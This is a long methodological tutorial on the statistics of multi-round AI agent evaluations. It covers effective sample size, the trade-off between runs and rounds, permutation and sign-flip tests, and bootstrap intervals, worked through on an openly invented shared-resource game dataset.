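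When every turn pair counted as an independent observation, 81 associations were significant. Schessl then applied two stricter tests to each. One replaced the number of turn pairs with the effective sample size $n(1-r)/(1+r)$, and the other resampled whole conversations. An association had to pass both tests, and 34 of the 81 (42%) failed at least one.

He also explored 152 of the conversations and set aside the other 50 to check which findings would replicate. Of the 44 associations that had passed the stricter, corrected tests, 25 (57%) replicated, compared with 30% of those that had passed only the ordinary test.

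This is some evidence that the correction removes the right findings, but it is weaker than it seems. Any stricter test tends to select stronger associations, and those replicate more often. A fairer test would compare the correction with an ordinary test whose p-value threshold is lowered to let through the same number of findings.

#### A formula for means applied to correlations

The study also has a mathematical problem. The formula $n(1-r)/(1+r)$ applies to the mean of one series, but Schessl was testing the correlation between two, a metric and a label. For two autoregressive series with neighbour correlations $r_x$ and $r_y$, the effective sample size is approximately

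$$n\,\frac{1-r_xr_y}{1+r_xr_y}.$$

Schessl gives the example of a metric with a neighbour correlation of $r$ = 0.8 over 200 turn pairs. Its correlation of 0.15 with a label has an ordinary p-value of 0.034. His formula reduces the effective sample size to 22 and raises the p-value to 0.51. If the label's own neighbour correlation is also 0.8, the two-series formula gives an effective sample size of 44. If it is 0.3, the formula gives 123 and a p-value of about 0.10. If the label varies independently from turn to turn, the effective sample size stays at 200.

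Autocorrelation inflates an ordinary test's false positive rate only when both the labels and the metric are autocorrelated. Schessl is therefore wrong to state that, if random labels replaced the real ones, an ordinary test on the most strongly autocorrelated metrics would give false positives about 70% of the time. Labels drawn independently for every turn have no serial correlation, so the test would keep its 5% false positive rate.

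The two-series formula may also explain why Schessl's results seem to conflict with his claim that the metric's autocorrelation is the decisive factor in whether a finding survives. All three significant findings for rolling-window metrics survived, even though those metrics had an average $r$ of 0.91, while both findings for compression metrics failed with an $r$ of 0.11. With two or three findings per group, this could be chance. It might also happen if the label's autocorrelation and the strength of the association matter as much as the metric's autocorrelation.

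Resampling whole conversations does not depend on this formula, so the problem affects only one of the two stricter tests. But the count of 34 failures combines both tests, so some of those associations may have failed only because the formula was unsuitable.

#### Few users

All 202 conversations came from five users. Conversations by the same person share that person's habits and interests, so resampling conversations still treats related data as independent. For a claim about users in general, the independent unit is the user, and five users provide very little evidence for such a claim. The conversations set aside for replication came from the same five users.

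The work also has a single author, who cannot release the conversations for privacy reasons, so nobody else can check the main result on the original data. Schessl warns that the 42% is specific to his conversations and metrics, and that other data sets may give higher or lower rates. Evaluators shouldn't apply it to published findings in general.

Schessl's measurements of the metrics themselves are more widely useful. Average correlations between neighbouring turns ranged from 0.057, for a metric that depends mostly on the latest change, to 0.928 for running totals. Neighbouring values of a running total are strongly correlated because each value contains all the earlier ones. The same would be true in a shared-resource game if the evaluator scored each round by the stock remaining instead of the amount taken.

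### Runs or rounds

The variance of a run average has two parts, the between-run variance $\sigma_b^2$ and the within-run variance $\sigma_w^2$ divided by the number of rounds. This is the earlier design-effect formula in another form. For a contrast between two arms with $n$ runs each,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{contrast})=\frac{2}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right).$$

More rounds reduce only the second part, while more runs reduce both. The evaluator can use the invented values of 0.0236 and 0.195 to compare designs before running any of them.

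| Runs per arm | Rounds per run | Rounds per arm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 0.129 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 0.119 |
| 4 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.109 |
| 8 | 20 | 160 | 0.091 |
| 16 | 10 | 160 | 0.073 |

Doubling the number of runs reduces the standard error by 29%, while doubling the number of rounds in each run reduces it by 8% at about the same cost. Even with unlimited rounds in each run, the standard error would fall by less than it would from adding four short runs.

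Miller derives a formula of the same form for questions that a model answers several times, with questions in place of runs and answers in place of rounds. He advises against adding answers once they contribute much less of the variance than the questions do. In the invented evaluation, 20 rounds already reduce the within-run part to 0.0097, less than half of the between-run part.

All of this assumes that the differences between runs persist across rounds. If they came entirely from correlation between rounds that fades as the rounds get further apart, doubling the rounds would reduce the standard error to about 0.093, almost as much as doubling the runs would. Adding runs is still the safer choice, because it works under either assumption.

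#### The cost of starting a run

Runs may cost more than the rounds in them. Someone may have to build a fresh environment, or the agent may need to read a long set of instructions before its first move. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* derives the best number of attempts per coding problem when new problems are expensive, and the same algebra gives the best number of rounds per run:

$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\times\frac{\text{cost of starting a run}}{\text{cost of one round}}}.$$

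In the invented evaluation, the ratio of the two variances is 8.3. If starting a run costs as much as ten rounds, the best length is about nine rounds. Twenty rounds would be best only if starting a run cost as much as about 48 rounds. The formula gives every round the same cost, but later rounds often cost more because the agent processes a longer history. This is another reason to prefer short runs.

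An evaluator should not shorten runs too far, because the length of a run is part of what the evaluation measures. An agent that slowly drains a pool may look restrained for nine rounds and then cause a collapse in round 15. The evaluator should first choose a length that gives the behaviour time to appear, then spend the rest of the budget on more runs.

#### How many runs

To choose the number of runs, the evaluator needs to decide how small an effect is worth detecting. A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size $\delta$ with about

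$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

runs per arm, where $V$ is the variance of the run summaries. The 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. For the invented evaluation, $V$ is 0.0333 with 20 rounds per run, so detecting an effect of 0.20, half the observed contrast, would take 14 runs per arm. With 40 rounds per run it would take 12, which saves two runs but adds 200 rounds. No number of rounds would reduce the requirement below ten runs.

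The formula relies on the normal distribution and underestimates the number of runs needed when its answer is only a few. A permutation test also requires a minimum number of runs before any result can be significant.

### How much agents vary in practice

An evaluator planning a first experiment has no variances to put into these formulas and may want to borrow them from published studies. Those figures are easy to misread because researchers use "run" to mean different things.

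Bjarnason and colleagues made ten passes over all 500 SWE-Bench-Verified tasks with each of 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature. The standard deviation between passes ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. They calculate that, at the median, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine passes per agent and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. The sample-size formula above gives the same numbers.

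The standard deviation of 1.5 points is for passes that each average 500 separate attempts. If these attempts are independent, the standard deviation for repeated attempts at a single task is √500 times larger, or about 34 points. The rates of the invented runs have a standard deviation of about 18 points within an arm. Each run of a shared-resource game is a single playthrough, so an evaluator who used 1.5 points to plan such an evaluation would plan far too few runs.

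Repeated multi-turn conversations are a closer comparison. *ICLR 2026 Outstanding Paper*, a note on *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), reports that when a model attempts the same multi-turn task ten times, its best and worst results are about 50 points apart. If the results are roughly normally distributed, that suggests a standard deviation of 15 to 20 points, similar to that of the invented data.

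Lowering the temperature does not reliably reduce this variation, and it can change the agent being measured. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, the standard deviation for one agent, Qwen3-32B with their own simple software, rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points at temperature zero. Another agent, based on DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature zero.

#### Correlations between attempts at the same task

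Other studies report intraclass correlations, but for repeated attempts at the same question. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, had agents attempt each question 64 times. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, the correlation was 0.66 at the middle level of difficulty and 0.30 at the hardest. On FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts, it was 0.50 for GPT-5 with web search, lower than for GPT-4o even though GPT-5 was more accurate. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, the median correlation for the 14 models in the main analysis was 0.74.

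These values are much higher than 0.11, but a high correlation here means that the agent reliably solves some questions and reliably fails others. The correlation depends on the mix of questions as well as on the agent, since a set of equally difficult questions would give a low correlation even for a fairly consistent agent. None of these figures can be used as the correlation between rounds of a run.

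They do help with the choice between more tasks and more attempts, although two of the studies seem to disagree. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* finds that unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that averaging repeated answers can greatly improve a comparison. In one example on SWE-Bench-Verified, averaging over five successive training checkpoints raised the difference between two versions of a model from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

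The results differ because they estimate different things. The 14% is for one model's score, where the main uncertainty comes from which problems the benchmark happens to contain. Wang compares two models on the same questions. Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so taking the difference question by question removes most of that uncertainty. It leaves the randomness of the answers, which repeating the questions can reduce.

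Matching seeds makes longer runs more worthwhile if the lasting differences between runs come from the starting state, because both runs in a pair share that state. However, repeated attempts soon diverged in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, so agents' own early choices may be a larger source of variation. Matching seeds doesn't reduce the variation from those choices, which an evaluator can average out only by making more runs.

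A small pilot can provide better values than any published study, but it needs enough runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* recommends two or three attempts per problem, which works there because the groups are problems, and about a hundred of them are enough to show how much groups differ. In a multi-round evaluation the groups are runs. Two or three runs would estimate the within-run variance well but the between-run variance very poorly, and the between-run variance is the larger part of the error in the invented example.

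## Testing a difference by permuting runs

A permutation test reassigns the labels of whole runs. It doesn't require a variance estimate or assume a normal distribution, so it suits evaluations with as few as four runs per arm. The evaluator first has to choose which number will represent each run.

### Choosing the run summary

The invented evaluation averages over all 20 rounds, which hides when the over-harvesting happened. An agent that over-harvests only in rounds 1 to 10 can have the same mean as one that over-harvests only in rounds 11 to 20. Other summaries, such as separate means for the two halves, can distinguish them.

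| Run summary | Over-harvests in rounds 1–10 | Over-harvests in rounds 11–20 | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over rounds | 0.50 | 0.50 | How often the agent over-harvests in a run |
| Mean of the last five rounds | 0 | 1.00 | How the agent behaves late in a run |
| Slope per round | −0.075 | +0.075 | Whether the agent gets better or worse |

The slope belongs to the straight line that best fits the round scores (0 or 1) against the round number.

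Summarizing a run by its late rounds works well when behaviour takes time to settle. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, Hirota, Kanna and colleagues (2026) had 50 agents repeatedly estimate a time of day after seeing their neighbours' estimates. They wanted to know what kind of agreement would eventually form, so they summarized each run from turn 20 onwards. To check whether this starting point affected the results, they also tried turns 15 and 25 while varying six other settings, and their main classifications were the same in all 2,187 combinations. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), a study of two-player games between language models, uses only the two agents' final actions, so each run scores 0, 0.5 or 1. Late-round summaries use less of each run and are usually noisier.

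A permutation test is valid with any of these summaries if the evaluator picks one before seeing the results. Trying them all and reporting the lowest p-value would raise the false positive rate.

#### Runs of unequal length

Weighting runs equally can give a very different result from pooling their rounds. If one pool collapses after 6 rounds, 5 of them over-harvested, and another lasts 20 rounds, 4 of them over-harvested, the average of the two rates is 0.52, which estimates the rate in a typical run. The *ratio of totals*, which divides all over-harvested rounds by all rounds played, is 9/26, or 0.35, and estimates the rate in a typical round. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports rates of behaviour both pooled and averaged per game. A permutation test can also use a ratio of totals, provided that each run keeps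 both its counts when its label changes.

The condition may also affect how long a run lasts, which is a harder problem. If the reminder helps pools survive, runs with it will include many late rounds, when the stock may be low and restraint difficult. Runs without it may collapse before those rounds. The reminder could then appear to increase over-harvesting because it kept the game going. Stopping rules can have a similar effect. Courtis and colleagues ended a game early if an agent spent more than 500 actions on one level, but they compared scores for the whole game, which is safer than comparing rates per action.

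An evaluator can compare only the opening rounds that every run is sure to reach, assign a fixed score to the rounds after a collapse, or use the number of rounds survived as the summary. Discarding the short runs would be a mistake because it would remove the collapses that the evaluation is meant to detect.

Analysts also need a rule for technical failures. Hirota and colleagues had agents score short passages of prose and excluded 27 of the 135 original runs. Most of the excluded runs had produced no usable data, and the others had gaps such as five consecutive turns without a valid response. If failures are more common in one arm, perhaps because its prompts are longer, the remaining runs may no longer be comparable across arms.

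### The exact test, step by step

All the invented runs last 20 rounds, so the mean over rounds raises none of these difficulties. The evaluator then does the following:

1. Calculate the observed contrast, 0.40.
2. List every way to split the eight runs into two groups of four. There are $\binom{8}{4}=70$.
3. Calculate the contrast for each split.
4. Count the splits whose contrast is at least as far from zero as 0.40, including the observed split.
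5. Divide that count by 70.

This is easy to do by hand because the eight rates add up to 4.0, so the contrast is always 1 minus half the sum of the rates labelled A. The contrast reaches 0.40 only when those four rates add up to 1.2 or less.

| Runs labelled A | Sum | Contrast, B minus A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 (observed) | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.70 | 1.3 | 0.35 |

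Only two splits qualify. Swapping the labels "A" and "B" in each gives contrasts of −0.45 and −0.40, which are just as far from zero. So four of the 70 splits count, and the p-value is 4/70, or 0.057.

R. A. Fisher introduced this reasoning in 1935 with an experiment of the same size, retold in *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024). A colleague said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher gave her eight cups in random order, four of each kind. If she was only guessing, her chance of sorting them all correctly was 1 in 70. Fisher counted only the perfect sorting, but the evaluator also has to count the mirror images, where the difference has the opposite sign, because the reminder could have made over-harvesting worse.

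If the reminder has no effect, each of the 70 splits was equally likely to be the observed one, so a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs in at most 5% of evaluations. With eight runs and no tied rates, the possible p-values are multiples of 2/70, and the two smallest are 0.029 and 0.057. A researcher who requires a p-value below 0.05 therefore has a false positive rate of 2.9%.

### Why shuffling rounds breaks the test

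An evaluator could use the same program to shuffle the 160 rounds instead of the eight runs. For the invented data, the p-value would be about 7 in 10 million, close to the 4 in 10 million from the earlier round-level calculation. The program would enumerate or sample the shuffles correctly, but it should be shuffling runs rather than rounds.

A run in arm A could have been in arm B, and all 20 of its rounds would have moved with it. Shuffling rounds separately puts some rounds from every run in each arm, which the evaluation could never have done. Good and bad runs then average out within each arm, so nearly all the shuffled contrasts are close to zero. Their standard deviation is 0.079, compared with 0.193 when whole runs are shuffled, which puts the observed contrast of 0.40 about five standard deviations from zero instead of two.

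Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, make the same point about genetics. Permutation assumes that the permuted items are independent, and genes usually aren't, so Phipson and Smyth recommend permuting the samples rather than the genes.

Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how badly round-level shuffling can fail on a related question, whether one learning agent influences another. They paired agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other, and shuffled one agent's actions across its whole run to see what chance would produce. All the agents explored less as training went on, so their actions showed a trend over time. Shuffling removed that trend from one agent in each pair, and the test falsely detected influence in 100% of pairs in one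 game and 99.95% in another. Shuffling only within short blocks of training time reduced these rates to 5.25% and 5.50%, but the rate was still too high, at 9.80%, when the first game had four learners instead of one.

### The smallest attainable p-value

The smallest p-value a permutation test can give is the share of splits that tie for the most extreme difference. With few runs, this minimum can be above the significance threshold, so the test cannot find a significant difference, however large the difference is.

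| Runs in each arm | Possible splits | Smallest attainable p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 2/70 = 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 2/252 = 0.0079 |
| 5 and 3 | 56 | 1/56 = 0.018 |
| 8 and 5 | 1,287 | 1/1,287 = 0.0008 |

When the arms are equal in size, swapping them turns any split into another with the same difference in the opposite direction, so at least two splits always count toward the two-sided p-value. This swap isn't possible when the arms are unequal, so a single split can be the most extreme.

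With three runs per arm, the p-value cannot reach 0.05, however large the effect. With four, it falls below 0.05 only if every run in one arm is higher than every run in the other. In the invented data, the arms overlap only because the 0.60 run in arm A is above the 0.50 run in arm B. Swapping those two results would raise the contrast only from 0.40 to 0.45, but would lower the p-value from 0.057 to 0.029. If the true effect is 0.40 and run rates are normally distributed with the spread seen here, the arms separate completely only about 57% of the time. With five runs per arm, some overlap is allowed, because the p-value stays below 0.05 as long as no more than 12 of the 252 splits are at least as extreme as the observed one.

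A published p-value is easier to interpret next to the smallest value the test could have produced. In one comparison, Hirota and colleagues had four runs with agents arranged in a ring and three with the connections between agents rearranged. The p-value was 0.0286, or 1/35, the lowest possible for those run counts. The results of the two arms did not overlap, so the p-value would have been the same if the difference had been ten times larger. A fourth run in the smaller arm would not have lowered the limit, because the minimum with four runs in each arm is 2/70, which is also 1/35. SocCogEval's p-value of 0.0008, from eight runs against five, was also the lowest possible.

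The limit matters more when researchers test many contrasts and apply a correction that requires smaller p-values. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) compares two versions of a system over seven matched seeds in 24 tests. With the correction used there, no result counts as significant unless at least one p-value is 0.0021 or lower. Seven pairs cannot give a p-value below about 0.016, so no result could have been significant with fewer than ten seeds. The researchers chose seven to fit their computing budget and did not claim that the number was adequate.

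When few rearrangements of the runs are possible, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sets an effect-size threshold in advance and uses the permutation test only as supporting evidence. That seems reasonable for three or four runs per arm, as long as the threshold really was set in advance.

### Matched runs

If the evaluator matched runs by seed, the *sign-flip test* exchanges labels only within pairs, because exchanging them between pairs would ignore the matching. Exchanging the two labels in a pair reverses the sign of that pair's difference, so $n$ pairs give $2^n$ combinations of signs. The p-value is the share of these combinations in which the mean difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

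Suppose the invented runs had been matched in the order the original table lists them. The differences would be 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.20, with the same mean of 0.40. Of the 16 combinations of signs, only all-positive and all-negative give a mean this far from zero, so the p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. This is higher than in the unmatched test, even though every pair favours the reminder.

With $n$ pairs, the smallest attainable p-value is $2/2^n$. Five pairs give 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so an evaluator needs at least six to get below 0.05. A pair with no difference doesn't count toward the six, because reversing the sign of zero changes nothing.

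Courtis and colleagues used both matched and unmatched tests. With five runs per condition, the lowest possible p-value was 0.0625 when they matched runs by run number and 0.0079 when they did not. It is better not to match runs that have only a run number in common.

#### Keeping related pairs together

When several pairs belong to one independent unit, their signs must change together. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents configure software environments, groups its tasks into 14 families that share files and structure, so its test reverses all the signs in a family together. When it compared Gemini-3.6-Flash with Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, 24 of the 16,384 possible sign combinations gave a result at least as extreme as the observed one, for a p-value of 0.0015. In the comparison with Claude-Sonnet-5, 9,728 combinations did, for a p-value of 0.59. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark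 of memory in coding agents, has three seeds for each of its 60 scenarios and reverses the signs of all three together.

#### Blocks

Evaluators often make runs in several blocks, for example on different days or with different games. If the blocks differ, evaluators should permute labels only within each block. Hirota and colleagues compared two levels of reasoning effort in two blocks, which differed in how many neighbours each agent could see. Each block had five runs per level, so its ten runs could be split into two groups of five in 252 ways. The two blocks together allow 252 × 252 = 63,504 assignments.

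Blocks also reduce the number of splits. If the evaluator had made the invented runs over two days, with two runs per arm each day, there would be 6 × 6 = 36 splits instead of 70. The smallest attainable p-value would rise from 0.029 to 0.056. An evaluator with so few runs should try to make them all under the same conditions.

### When there are too many splits to list

Ten runs per arm can be split in 184,756 ways, which a computer can check quickly. Twenty per arm can be split in about 138 billion. The usual solution is to draw some splits at random and count how many are at least as extreme as the observed one. If $b$ of $m$ random splits are, the obvious estimate of the p-value is $b/m$. Phipson and Smyth show that this is too small and recommend

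$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

The observed split is one of the possible splits, so it belongs in the count. If the condition has no effect, the observed contrast is equally likely to take any rank among the $m$ random ones. The chance that $b$ is zero is then $1/(m+1)$, and $b/m$ would give a p-value of zero each time that happens. With 20 random splits, rejecting whenever $b/m$ is 0.05 or less gives a false positive rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 splits the rate is 5.1%. That excess over 5% hardly matters for a single test, but p-values of zero can matter a great deal over many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would have a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple tests would remove them.

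*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the formula and states its assumptions. When the same split can be drawn more than once, the formula slightly overstates the p-value, which is safer than understating it.

The number of random draws also limits how small the p-value can be. Ezaki and colleagues used 5,000 draws, so they could not report a p-value below 1/5,001, or about 0.0002. More draws would lower that limit, but they cannot make up for a lack of runs. With four completely separated runs per arm, a million random splits would still give a p-value of about 0.029, because only 70 different splits exist. Counting the possible splits first can show that sampling is unnecessary. The original plan for *FDE-Bench* was to draw 20,000 random combinations, more than the 16,384 that exist, and a later analysis checked all 16,384 instead.

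### What the test can reject

The null hypothesis depends on how the runs got their labels. Suppose the evaluator prepared eight starting states and drew lots to decide which four would get the reminder. The null hypothesis is then that the reminder has no effect on any run, so each run would have ended with the same rate with or without it. The random draw is enough to justify the test, even if the starting states are very different.

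More often, an evaluator makes four runs with the reminder and four without. The hypothesis is then that both arms' results come from the same distribution, with the same mean, spread and shape. This version of the test relies on the runs being independent and on nothing else differing between the arms.

Neither hypothesis is quite the same as "the reminder has no effect on the average", which is easiest to see in matched runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which uses the sign-flip test to compare training runs, points out that the two labels in a pair must be interchangeable, or the differences must be symmetric around zero. Equal means are not enough. Suppose a reminder reduces over-harvesting by 0.05 in nine pairs out of ten and increases it by 0.45 in the tenth, so that its average effect is zero. With six pairs, there is a 53% chance that all six show the small improvement,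 in which case the sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.031. It would be correct to conclude that the reminder changes outcomes, but wrong to conclude that it helps on average.

### Unequal spread and unequal numbers of runs

A similar problem affects unmatched runs when one arm has more runs and the other arm's results vary more. This can easily happen if an evaluator already has many runs of a standard agent and can afford only a few of a new one.

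Let arm A have $n_A$ runs with variance $\sigma_A^2$, and arm B have $n_B$ runs with variance $\sigma_B^2$. The true variance of the contrast is

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B}.$$

Shuffling the labels mixes the two arms, so each shuffled arm contains runs of both kinds. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, derive the variance of the shuffled contrasts in large samples. When the true means are equal, it works out as

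$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_B}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_A}.$$

Shuffling in effect divides each agent's variance by the other agent's number of runs instead of its own. Suppose the new agent has 10 runs with a standard deviation of 0.30, and the standard agent has 40 runs with a standard deviation of 0.10. The true standard error is 0.096, but the shuffled contrasts have a standard deviation of only 0.057. If the two agents have the same mean, a test at the 5% level will report a difference about 25% of the time. If the two standard deviations were swapped, the false positive rate would be about 0.1%, and the test would miss many real differences. Chung and Romano warn that a researcher can even report an increase when the true effect is a small decrease.

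Their remedy is to *studentise* the contrast, which means dividing it by its estimated standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar{x}_B-\bar{x}_A}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of an arm's run summaries and $s^2$ is their variance. The evaluator recalculates the contrast and the standard error for every split, then counts the splits in which $t$ is at least as far from zero as the observed value. The test remains exact if the two distributions are the same. If only the means are the same, its false positive rate approaches 5% as the number of runs grows.

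#### Why equal numbers make studentising unnecessary

If both arms have $n$ runs, the two variance formulas are identical, so the problem largely disappears. Studentising also leaves the p-value exactly as it was. To see why, let $D$ be the contrast for a split and $Q$ the sum of the squared distances of all the run summaries from their overall mean. $Q$ is the same for every split because the eight rates never change. Part of it, $nD^2/2$, comes from the distance between the two arm means, and the rest is variation within the arms. The squared studentised contrast is therefore

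$$t^2=\frac{n(n-1)\,D^2}{Q-nD^2/2}.$$

As $D$ moves away from zero, the top of this fraction grows and the bottom shrinks, so $t$ also moves away from zero and both statistics put the splits in the same order. For the invented data, $Q$ is 0.52 and the observed $t$ is 3.10. The split with a contrast of 0.45 has a $t$ of 4.60, and the mirror images of these two splits have $t$ values of $-3.10$ and $-4.60$. No other split is as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is still 4/70.

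#### Limits of the remedy

Studentising works less well with few runs. Chung and Romano simulated tests of medians, which have a similar problem even when the groups are the same size. They tested at the 5% level, using two normal distributions with the same median but different spreads. With 101 observations in each group, studentising reduced the false positive rate from 23% to 6%. With 13 in one group and 21 in the other, the rate fell only from 15.2% to 14.6%.

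These figures do not apply directly to means, but they are a good reason not to rely on studentising when each arm has few runs. Planning equal numbers of runs is a simpler protection. If the arms already have unequal numbers of runs, the evaluator should use the studentised test and report the spread of each arm, since a low p-value may partly reflect a difference in spread.

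## Putting an interval on the difference by resampling runs

A permutation test gives a p-value, but an evaluator also wants to know how large the effect might be. The *run-level bootstrap* is a common way to find a plausible range. It resamples whole runs with replacement and measures how much the difference varies across resamples. It works with almost any run summary, but its usual interval is too narrow when there are few runs.

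### The procedure

For the invented data, the evaluator does the following:

1. Draw four runs with replacement from arm A, keeping all 20 rounds of each run together.
2. Draw four runs from arm B in the same way.
3. Calculate the contrast between the two resampled arms.
4. Repeat many times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting contrasts.

One draw might give 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 in arm A and 0.50, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 in arm B. The means are 0.275 and 0.725, so the contrast is 0.45.

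With so few runs, a computer can list every possible draw instead of sampling. Each arm has 4⁴ = 256 equally likely draws, so the two arms together have 65,536. The contrasts from these draws range from −0.10 to 0.70, and 27 of them are zero or lower. The interval between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, called the *percentile interval*, is 0.175 to 0.60.

Larger evaluations have too many possible resamples to list. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends 10,000 random resamples for routine work and 15,000 or more when accuracy matters, so that two people who analyse the same data get nearly the same interval. As with random permutations, more resamples cannot make up for a lack of runs, because the resampled contrasts still centre on the observed 0.40, whatever the true effect is.

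Resampling runs is most useful for quantities that have no simple standard-error formula. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had agents archive files whose locks changed during each run. They calculated a violation rate, the number of commands aimed at locked files divided by the number of eligible attempts, and resampled whole runs. For the model Qwen3-8B, with 500 runs per condition, reasoning before each action reduced the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. Keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt reduced it by only another 0.5 points, with an interval that included zero. They also used the bootstrap to put an upper bound of 7.6% on the ratio of the second effect to the first.

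If runs are matched, the evaluator should draw whole pairs, for the same reason that a sign-flip test exchanges labels only within pairs. Software often calls the resampled units "clusters". For example, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a library with a function that resamples whole clusters. An evaluator would need to specify the run as the cluster, since the program can't determine which rounds share a history.

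### Resampling rounds

Drawing 80 rounds with replacement from each arm would be pseudoreplication, because it treats rounds from the same run as independent. The interval would be about 0.26 to 0.54, almost the same as the one from the formula for independent rounds.

A subtler mistake is to resample in two stages, first drawing runs and then drawing 20 rounds with replacement within each chosen run. Both runs and rounds involve chance, but the variation between run rates already includes the chance variation from 20 rounds, and the second stage adds it again.

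The job site Indeed described a simulation of this effect on its engineering blog, in which a language model labelled 200 inputs five times each. Resampling whole inputs gave 95% intervals that contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time. Adding a second stage, which resampled the labels within each input, raised coverage to 98.9% and made the intervals about 30% wider. The double counting was especially large in this simulation because the repeated labels were almost uncorrelated, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.025. If all the labels for each input were the same, the second stage would change nothing.

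For the invented data, the second stage raises the bootstrap standard error from 0.112 to 0.131. That is close to the 0.129 from the ordinary formula because the extra noise roughly offsets a different error that makes the run-level bootstrap interval too narrow. An evaluator shouldn't rely on this coincidence, because with 100 rounds per run and the same rates, the second stage would add much less noise and the standard error would be 0.116.

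Resampling within groups is correct when the evaluator treats the groups as fixed, as with a fixed list of tasks. The bootstrap then keeps every task and resamples only the attempts at each one.

### Why the percentile interval is too narrow

The bootstrap treats the four observed rates in an arm as if they were the whole population of possible runs. The variance of that small population is the sum of squared distances from the mean divided by $n$. The usual estimate divides by $n-1$ because the runs lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. The bootstrap standard error is therefore too small by a factor of

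$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}},$$

which is 0.866 for four runs and explains the difference between 0.112 and 0.129.

This factor depends on the number of runs in each arm, not the total. Hesterberg met this problem while teaching a course for the UK's Department of Work and Pensions, which wanted to bootstrap a survey of welfare cheating with only two people in each sampling group. The bootstrap standard error would have been √(1/2), or about 0.71, times the correct size, however many groups the survey had.

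The second problem is that the standard error is itself an estimate. Four runs may happen to be unusually alike, and the percentile interval doesn't account for that. A *t interval* accounts for it by replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one that depends on the number of runs.

Hesterberg calculated the combined effect of both problems for the mean of one group of normally distributed data. An accurate 95% interval would miss the true mean 2.5% of the time on each side.

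| Observations | Bootstrap standard error, relative to the usual one | Misses on each side | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.894 | 7.7% | 84.6% |
| 10 | 0.949 | 4.8% | 90.4% |
| 20 | 0.975 | 3.6% | 92.8% |
| 40 | 0.987 | 3.0% | 94.0% |

For a difference between two arms of four runs each, with equal spread, the same calculation gives coverage of about 86%. If the reminder had no effect, the interval would exclude zero about 14% of the time.

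### The t interval

The Welch version of the t interval allows the two arms to have different spreads. It uses the standard error of 0.129 and takes its multiplier from a t distribution with

$$\nu=\frac{\left(s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A-1}+\dfrac{(s_B^2/n_B)^2}{n_B-1}}$$

degrees of freedom. Here $\nu$ is 5.2, the multiplier is 2.55, and the interval is 0.40 ± 0.33, or about 0.07 to 0.73. It is half as wide again as the percentile interval.

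The t interval assumes that run summaries are roughly normal, and four runs are too few to check this. Strong skewness can make the interval inaccurate even in large samples. Hesterberg tested the t and percentile intervals on simulated exponential data, which have a long tail on one side. The t interval needed about 5,000 observations, and the percentile interval about 2,400, before the chance of missing the true value on each side was between 2.25% and 2.75%, close to the intended 2.5%.

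Over-harvesting rates must lie between 0 and 1, so they are unlikely to be as skewed as exponential data unless most runs are close to one end. The number of rounds until a collapse, or the cost of a run, could be that skewed. Even for the exponential data, the t interval was more accurate than the percentile interval with up to 34 observations. Hesterberg's results suggest that the t interval is better for small samples and the percentile bootstrap for large ones, roughly the reverse of what many people think.

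### Other bootstrap intervals

Statisticians have developed several alternatives to the percentile interval. Applied to the eight invented runs, they disagree considerably.

| Method | 95% interval for the contrast |
|---|---|
| Percentile | 0.175 to 0.60 |
| Basic | 0.20 to 0.625 |
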